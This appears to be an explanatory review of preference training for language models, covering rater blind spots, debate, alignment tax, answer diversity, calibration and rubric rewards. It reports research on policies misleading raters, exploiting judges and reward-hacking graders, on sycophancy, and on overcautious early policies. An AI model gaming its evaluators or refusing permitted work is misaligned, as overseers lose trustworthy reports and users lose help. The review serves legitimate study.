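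A suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose another installation always works and is worth 4, but the log is blank unless the assistant prints a long report, which annoys the user and lowers the value to 3. A rater who thinks a blank log means only a 50% chance of success scores the installation 2. With the report, the rater scores it 3, so training favours the report even though the user would be better off without it.

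This is *overjustification*, in which the policy corrects the rater's underestimate of its work but leaves the user worse off. Having raters trust silent logs more wouldn't solve the problem, because skipping the installation would produce the same log, and earn the same score, as installing quietly.

Emmons compares the two failures to a child whose parents have asked for a clean house. The child can sweep dirt under the couch, or can keep carrying the broom past the parents while they try to watch television, so that they see the child working.

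Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the same events always produce the same log and no policy both looks best and is best. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller. When answers are either right or wrong, the average overestimate is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, which is closely related to the last column of Wen and colleagues' results.

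Training could in principle account for what raters can't see. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the method in four toy cases, it found the best policy in three. But outside such examples, nobody knows exactly what raters believe. Some information is also missing from raters' choices. For example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user minds having them off.

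### Evidence helps more than verdicts

The other option is to give evaluators more information. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an early success in which evaluators who read a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. More recent experiments have had mixed results, partly because people tend to trust an AI assistant even when its conclusions are wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by asking people to check factual sentences written by Gemini. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On these sentences, the team compared unassisted people with nine groups who saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

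Search results shown with quotations from the sources were the only kind of help that significantly improved people's overall accuracy, from about 69% to 73%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached about 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Overall, the extra information brought no significant gain.

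The most accurate method used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. In a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy had risen to 82.7% on the full set, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

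Giving people more time to do their own research may not be enough either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions each, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers read an AI's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was usually right, but not always. Half of them also got a list of points to investigate, written by the same AI.

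The group with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and the group without it 74%. Either group would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's answer every time. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They think this was partly because people already knew some answers that the AI didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

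### Debate

In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed questions with an AI, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those who had done so did better when the AI's own answer was wrong. These cases are especially important for training, because a wrong answer earns a reward if the judge accepts it.

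In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Researchers often compare this with a single adviser who argues for the correct answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the adviser as a stand-in for the feedback in ordinary RLHF. It tests people on little-known developments in science and technology, while *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) uses claims about COVID-19.

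| Experiment | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

A single persuasive adviser can talk people out of a correct answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. Debate helped most among people whose general views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus. Among sceptics, its advantage over a single adviser was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

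Many errors remained after debate in both experiments. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the final accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, though many of the judges had started with a false belief about the topic. Panels that used weighted voting reached 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were less consistent, which matters because AI models now supply much of the preference feedback. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Earlier work that Carro and colleagues review suggests debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, or are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

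Most of these experiments test judges on answers from models that had not been trained to persuade them. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that included such training. Kenton and others found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. Wells and others used a weaker AI model as the judge and improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

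## Does preference training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Preference training mostly brings out existing abilities. One round changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, making some more common and others rarer. Over many rounds, a very rare answer can become the usual one, which makes it harder to distinguish bringing out an ability from adding one. The training also has drawbacks, because it makes answers less varied and the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right.

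### What "more able" can mean

Suppose a pretrained model gets the question about warfarin and ibuprofen a hundred times. Five of its continuations warn about bleeding and twenty say the combination is fine. The other 75 are more questions, as if the prompt came from a web forum. A more able model might do any of three things:

- give a correct answer that the old model could never give
- give the warning 90 times instead of five
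- give the warning as a direct reply instead of burying it in an invented forum thread.

Only the first is strictly a new ability, but a user who asks once would notice the other two just as much. A benchmark that asks each question once can't show whether the model couldn't give an answer before or now just gives it more often. Researchers have to sample many answers to each question to see the difference.

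### What the formula allows

Preference training starts from a model called the reference policy. Ideal training multiplies the probability that this model gives each answer by exp(b × r), where r is the answer's reward and b is a positive constant, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. An answer with zero probability before training therefore still has zero probability afterward, however high its reward.

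Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit concerns rare answers. If an answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward 1 point above every other answer's, training at b = 1 raises its probability to 2.7 in a million, b = 10 to about 2%, and b = 20 to more than 99%. In theory, then, strong enough optimisation can make almost any answer common. But the increase at b = 20 would require nearly 14 nats of KL divergence, and the reward model would have to correctly score an answer that raters had probably never seen.

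Training is more limited in practice, because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training. In their reinforcement learning stage, Ouyang and colleagues sampled about 256,000 answers to 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. If one in a hundred of a model's answers to a prompt is excellent, eight samples will include an excellent one only about 8% of the time.

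Developers can also repeat the process, using each trained policy as the next reference policy. With the same reward, k ideal rounds at strength b have the same solution as one round at strength k × b. In practice, repeated rounds can still change a model much more than a single round, because answers too rare to appear in the first round appear in the second, where raters can compare them and developers can fit a new reward model.

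Training on easier problems can also improve a model's performance on harder ones, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time, even though no sample during training contained the full solution. For practical purposes, the model has gained an ability, although it could already do each step some of the time. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots are a clearer example of gaining an ability, since they started out moving at random.

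Repeated rounds of training need varied samples. *PRISM* (2026) describes how improvement stalls once a policy's attempts are all variants of the same solution, because there is then no new kind of solution to reinforce.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

InstructGPT is the best-known demonstration of how much preference training can bring out of a model. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly contained no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was better at giving customers what they had asked for.

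In one example, a user pastes in some code and asks what a list in it is for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as in an exam. InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues add that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time, so the ability was already there. Fine-tuning brought it out with little computation, less than 2% of what pretraining had taken for the largest model.

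Scores on several standard benchmarks fell, however. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax*. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
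| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

RLHF seems to have caused most of the damage in reading and translation, and also nearly all of the large gain on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. (The comparison with the demonstrations column is approximate, because the RLHF models started from a slightly different fine-tuned version.)

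The team prevented most of these losses by also training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text during RLHF, as the last column shows. Increasing the KL penalty didn't prevent them, even at 100 times the usual penalty on the smallest model. One likely reason is that the penalty measures how much the model's outputs change only on the training prompts. As Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* points out, a model has enough parameters to change a great deal elsewhere while staying close to its starting point on those prompts.

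Later developers have reported both gains and losses. Interconnects quotes a 2024 announcement in which Alibaba's Qwen team said that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. In another announcement it quotes from that year, Meta credited preference training with large gains in reasoning and coding for Llama 3. Meta said the model already produced the right reasoning some of the time, and training on rankings taught it to select that reasoning. If so, the training made the model succeed more often without adding new abilities.

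### Is alignment superficial?

The *superficial alignment hypothesis* is the strongest claim that later training only brings out what pretraining put in. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

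LIMA shows that a developer can build a decent assistant without preference training. It is much weaker evidence about what preference training adds, because DaVinci003 and GPT-4, which LIMA was compared with, were built on different pretrained models from LIMA's. The comparisons also counted ties in LIMA's favour.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a prompt instead of fine-tuning. They gave pretrained models some rules and three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. On the team's own test, the prompted models matched or beat the official fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B.

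Researchers took answers from the trained Llama-2-7B and checked, at each token, what the untrained version would have written next. The two models had the same first choice 77.7% of the time, and the trained model's token was among the untrained model's top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in words like "However" and "sorry" that set tone and structure.

These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. At each position, the untrained model was continuing the trained model's answer rather than its own. In a 200-token answer, a 22% disagreement rate means about 44 different tokens, and just one, such as "However", can reverse the advice that follows.

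Prompting also did less well on a more standard test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. The pretrained GPT-4 with Lin and colleagues' prompt scored 6.50, and the finished GPT-4 scored 8.99. Most of the gap was in the second turn, where they scored 5.04 and 9.03. The prompt contained only single-turn examples, which explains part of the second-turn gap. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but the official trained version scored 7.73.

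They also found that a base model's score depends heavily on how its answers are sampled. A pretrained Mistral model given no examples scores 6.61 if it always takes the most probable token, against 7.00 with the prompt. Random sampling lowers the base model's score sharply but barely affects the trained version. This suggests that training works partly by removing poor continuations that the base model occasionally produces.

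*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) challenged the hypothesis using school mathematics. One copy of Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The first got 14.7% of test problems right and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the less accurate model's 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model's 0.24% of the time. Much of the early support for the hypothesis came from such comparisons, which reward a chatbot's manner.

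Mistakes in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning kept falling as more were added. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification at best. Their results show that training improves more than style. But because the test gave each model only one try per question, it can't show whether the models gained the ability to reach the right answers or just reached them more often. The training also used demonstrations rather than preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference training.

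*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of an ability a model already has. It defines a task's complexity, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, some training data or changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, the model must have already contained nearly everything the task requires.

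On school mathematics, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program that short is too small to teach arithmetic, so this is good evidence that the model already had the ability. The 7-billion-parameter pretrained version needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference.

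Post-training also raised the best score the team could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8% for a smaller model, SmolLM3. This suggests that post-training did more than make existing abilities easier to access. But the post-training data included the benchmark's own training problems, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues may have missed short programs that would raise the pretrained model's score. They also measured post-training as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from preference training.

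### Less varied answers

If training makes favoured answers more common, it must make others rarer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures this effect by comparing three versions of the same model, which are the pretrained Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and Zephyr, which was also trained with DPO. Each version answered 200 questions ten times, and answers with similar wording were grouped together. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after the demonstrations and to 8.01 after DPO. The paper calls DPO the main cause because it more than doubled the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group, from 1.5% to 4.0%. However, the two stages reduced the average number of groups by about the same amount.

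Preference training may do less to make answers alike when they are compared by meaning instead of wording. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models. The answers were already very similar after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made them only modestly more similar.

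Researchers suspect that the sameness begins in pretraining. To test this, they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, then asked it 100 times for a metaphor about time. The most common image was a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not displace the river, which still appeared 48% of the time. Adding one example of the image that was already most common for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

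Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify such habits but not introduce them, which is a little too strong, since the sandwich did take hold after five to seven copies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning does not always reduce variety and can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

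Raters add a push of their own. Zhang and others, who proposed a technique called Verbalized Sampling in 2025, found that raters tend to favour text that a pretrained model considers more likely, even between equally correct answers. The reweighting formula shows what follows. Suppose this taste adds a × log ref(y) to each answer's reward. Among equally good answers, the trained probabilities are then proportional to

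ref(y)^(1 + a × b)

With a = 0.1, raters choosing between two equally good answers pick one that is ten times as likely as the other only 56% of the time. But at b = 10 the exponent is 2, so that answer becomes a hundred times as likely as the other. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove this effect.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases, they favoured one option by odds of over a million to one. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that pretrained models were better than their aligned versions at generating random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and writing creatively. The aligned models picked the number 7 disproportionately often and became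 almost fully predictable in some game positions, and their writing was pleasant rather than original.

Much of the lost variety is still inside the model. A prompting method called Verbalized Sampling recovers some of it. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once worked about as well.

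### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Preference training instead adjusts the probabilities to increase reward.

Suppose a model gives one option a 70% probability and another 30%, and the likelier option is right 70% of the time in such cases. If the reward model scores the likelier option 1 point higher, ideal training raises its probability to 86% at b = 1 and to nearly 100% at b = 10. The model's top choice and accuracy don't change, but it is now overconfident. OpenAI reported a change in this direction in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training and matched it less well afterwards.

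Preference training can make a model sound more or less confident, depending on what raters reward. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model was overcautious because they had told labelers to reward humility. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive answers would have trained a model to sound more confident.

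Researchers have tried several ways to correct overconfidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) cites work on asking trained models to state their confidence and on correcting overconfidence in the reward model. Another common check is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of doubt. This check becomes less reliable when the model's answers lose variety. In *The Alignment Tax*, one aligned model, Qwen3-14B, gave ten similar answers to 28.5% of questions, so on those questions the check would find no sign of doubt, whether or not the answer was right.

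### One try or many

Whether these costs matter depends on how many tries the model gets. Imagine two models. The Spread model is right 40% of the time on every question. The Fixed model is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest. This is how often each produces at least one right answer:

| Tries per question | Spread model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
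| 5 | 92% | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

Preference training can turn the first model into the second. Suppose the reward model scores right answers 1 point higher on 60% of questions and wrong answers 1 point higher on the other 40%. At b = 10, ideal training makes the policy right almost every time on the first group and almost never on the second. Its one-try accuracy rises by half. In the strict sense of ability, it has got worse, because there are now questions it practically never answers correctly. (Researchers have a similar dispute about training on verifiable rewards.)

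The Fixed model is better for someone who asks a chatbot one question and acts on the reply. But asking again won't expose a mistake, because the model will repeat it.

The Spread model is better when something can check the answers, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. It can find a right answer to every question, in two and a half tries on average. It is also the better starting point for more training, because it produces right answers to reinforce on every question. Real models gain less from extra tries than the table suggests, because their tries aren't independent. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that repeated sampling helps with mathematical proofs only when the samples follow different lines of reasoning.

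Without a checker, one can take the most common of many answers. This works well for the Spread model if its wrong answers are all different, because the right answer is then the most common. If it makes the same mistake the other 60% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy, and the majority of 11 tries is right only about 25% of the time. In that case the Fixed model is the better choice for any number of tries.

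## What happens when the training objective is changed?

Changing the training objective changes what a model gets better at, and often what it gets worse at. Developers can train the same starting model to be more obliging, more cautious or warmer. Which version is best depends on what people want from it.

### Helpful or harmless

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers brought tasks to a model and picked the better of two replies. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse of the two.

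A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data or only on the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other set. If the two qualities were unrelated, it would have scored about 50%, so the choices in the two sets must often have conflicted. Training on both sets largely solved the problem, especially for big models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones.

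Some of the early policies were still unbalanced and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A flat refusal gets a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. A better reply to a dangerous request would explain the problem and perhaps talk the person out of it. But the crowdworkers had marked only the worst replies, so the data contained little guidance on what a good one looked like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the imbalance.

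### Better outright, or only a trade

One model is outright better than another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, which economists call a Pareto improvement. If each model scores higher than the other on at least one objective, which one is better depends on how much weight each objective gets.

Suppose a developer trains two new models, A and B, from the same starting model and scores all three out of 100 for helpfulness and harmlessness. The last three columns give the overall score, w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness, for three values of the weight w.

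| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 80 | 40 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 68 | 65 | 62 |

B beats the starting model at every weight w. A is better than the starting model in some ways and worse in others, so it beats the starting model only if w is above 0.25, and beats B only if w is above 0.6. Measuring A and B more carefully wouldn't settle which is better, because the choice of w is a judgement about what matters, and people may disagree about it.

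Developers choose w whether or not they write it down. Bai and colleagues changed it when they changed the mixture of prompts.

Whether a model is an outright improvement also depends on which objectives are on the list. If B's answers are longer than the starting model's and brevity is added to the list, B is a trade too, because it does worse on brevity. With enough objectives, almost every change to a model makes it better on some and worse on others.

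### A warmer model

Companies also train models to be friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of this on five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their content, and fine-tuned each model on the results. This method uses demonstrations rather than preferences, so it separates the effect of the goal from the effects of RLHF.

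The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. It shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

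Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **General damage.** Scores on broad knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Length.** The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points.
- **Fine-tuning itself.** The team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and condition, their error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

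Asking the original models to be warm, with no training at all, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment also needed a control trained on the original replies instead of the warm rewrites. They ran one on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. On the three question sets that both teams scored for accuracy, their figures imply an average loss of about 6 points with either the warm or the original replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between training on long chats and testing with short factual questions. Another possible cause is that the original replies came from an older ChatGPT, and imitating an older model may make a newer one less accurate.

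This objection is serious because a cold, concise style suits trivia questions, so the cold training may have hidden some of the damage that fine-tuning did. But Shi and colleagues tested only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily, and their control doesn't explain why sadness widened the gap.

Their own results also suggest that warmth has a downside. They built a second dataset from the same kinds of tasks as the tests and trained one version of each model to be warm on every task. Accuracy mostly didn't fall, but scores on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure fell for all three models, by 9 to 23 points. For each model, a version trained to match its tone to the task, such as being firm about false beliefs and warm toward people in distress, did better on this test. The test has only 125 questions, so the exact sizes of these differences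 are uncertain.

The opposite adjustment also has a drawback. *FIGS* (2026) measures both sycophancy and failures to validate a user who deserves it. It reports that instructing eight models to be factual made all of them less sycophantic, but seven became significantly more likely to withhold deserved validation. About half of the new failures were severe.

The trade-off between warmth and safety may be avoidable, however. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made models both warmer and safer, though they scored modestly lower on a general knowledge test.

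### Looking good and succeeding

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that a reward model is "just a vibe check". It gives high scores to the kinds of answers raters tend to like, without checking whether they solve the problem. A program that plays Go can learn from whether it won. If it learned instead from a model of which board positions people liked the look of, it would get good at producing attractive positions, and would soon find strange ones that the model mistakenly scored highly. For the same reason, Karpathy argued, RLHF can't run for very long before the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

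The argument is strongest when a wrong answer can look right, as with the advice about warfarin. It is weaker for jokes, because their main purpose is to make people laugh.

Karpathy also said that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model in an open domain and at scale. That soon changed for mathematics and code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made training on checkable answers central. Karpathy's harder question was what would count as winning when the task is to summarise an article.

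Developers now draw rewards from four main sources, and each gives "better" a different meaning:

| Source of reward | What a better answer is | What the reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | One that a reader prefers | Errors the reader can't find in the time available |
| AI judge with written principles | One that fits the principles, as the judge interprets them | Anything the principles omit or the judge misreads |
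| Itemised rubric | One that meets more of the listed criteria | Faults that nobody listed |
| Automatic check | One with the right final result | Reasoning, clarity and untested cases |

Raters can respond to qualities that nobody has managed to write down, such as charm, but charm can also mislead them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised ratings but also increased the use of weasel words and unverified claims.

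Written principles let anyone read and object to the standard a model is trained on, which is impossible with the unstated tastes of a few dozen contractors. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used human comparisons only for helpfulness. For harmlessness, an AI model compared answers using a short list of principles. The AI judge still has to apply the principles properly, though. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found that a judge using a constitution that discouraged sycophancy still produced a reward model that favoured sycophancy.

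A friendly tone has no effect on an automatic check. A proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal proof, is the hardest to fool, although it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Program tests are easier to fool, as when Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs that passed only the two easiest tests. Checking only the final answer misses bad reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind a trained model's correct answers to six very hard contest problems and found it valid for only four.

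### Do checkable rewards extend ability?

Yue and colleagues mainly studied whether training on checkable rewards teaches models to solve new problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

With one try per problem, the trained models did better than the models they started from. With tens or hundreds of tries, the starting models overtook them. On one set of problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its trained version. As training went on, success on the first try rose while the share of problems solved in 256 tries fell. This resembles the change from the Spread model to the Fixed model in the earlier example, except that here the reward came from an answer key.

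The starting models also tended to assign high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce those solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps models produce correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't give them new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve more problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes pass@k as a measure, because it counts a problem as solved even if the model, given enough tries, reaches the right number by bad reasoning. The paper instead counts a try only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, the trained models did better at every k.

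This objection matters for mathematics, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved. The starting model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. They also found the crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

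An older result shows the crossover isn't inevitable. Bai and colleagues tested a 52-billion-parameter coding model before and after RLHF on ordinary conversation, and the RLHF version solved more programming problems at every k they tried, up to 100. They chose the best sampling settings for each model and each k, which helps a model whose answers have become less varied. The gains were modest, and a good prompt did slightly better than RLHF.

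*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of Yue and colleagues' finding but attributes it to the way developers usually train models. Training can't reinforce a correct solution that the model never samples. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries. A group of 16 samples will include a correct solution only about 0.16% of the time, so the model almost never learns from that problem. Yet given 1,024 tries, the starting model will solve it about 10% of the time. The paper proposes a curriculum that gives the model some structure to build on, so that it starts to sample correct solutions to problems that were beyond its reach.

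There is also evidence that some of the gains depend little on the answer key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models improved substantially even when the reward was spurious. A reward that carries no information about correctness can't teach a model new mathematics, so those gains must have come from abilities the models already had.

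Together, the results suggest that the training runs of 2025 mostly made existing solutions more common, but they don't establish a limit on what training can achieve. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers call for longer training, better exploration and interaction with an environment over many turns.

### Tasks without a single right answer

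Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. The usual way to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks is a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one particular prompt that an AI grader marks as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

A checkable answer is then the special case with one criterion. For the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, a rubric using their weights might look like this:

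| Criterion | Weight | Warm answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Avoids saying that ibuprofen is safe for him | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Tells him to check with a doctor | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 0.3 | no | no |

The warm answer scores 0 and the blunt one scores about 0.90 (2.6 / 2.9). The rubric supplies the medical knowledge that the rater lacked.

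Gunjal and colleagues had AI models write most of their rubrics, usually with a reference answer to work from. In one experiment, they trained models on medical conversations and tested them on HealthBench, which grades medical responses against criteria written by doctors. Models trained on scores from an AI judge that had neither a reference answer nor a rubric scored 23.9%. Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric written without one raised this to about 32%, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. In all the rubric runs, the judge read the criteria and then gave a single overall score, which worked better than adding up the criteria's weights.

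GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect that grader's biases. On a multiple-choice science test, which was less exposed to this problem, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on plain scores by up to 7% in relative terms.

Mahmoud and colleagues later found that GPT-4o-mini was a weak grader, agreeing with a panel of three stronger models on only 76 to 83% of criteria. They trained a policy against it and checked the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of training and 65% later. The grader gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. Scores on HealthBench rose for the first 200 steps, but by step 450 they had lost a quarter of that gain. With a stronger grader, the panel rejected 15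 to 21% of new credits, and the share didn't grow.

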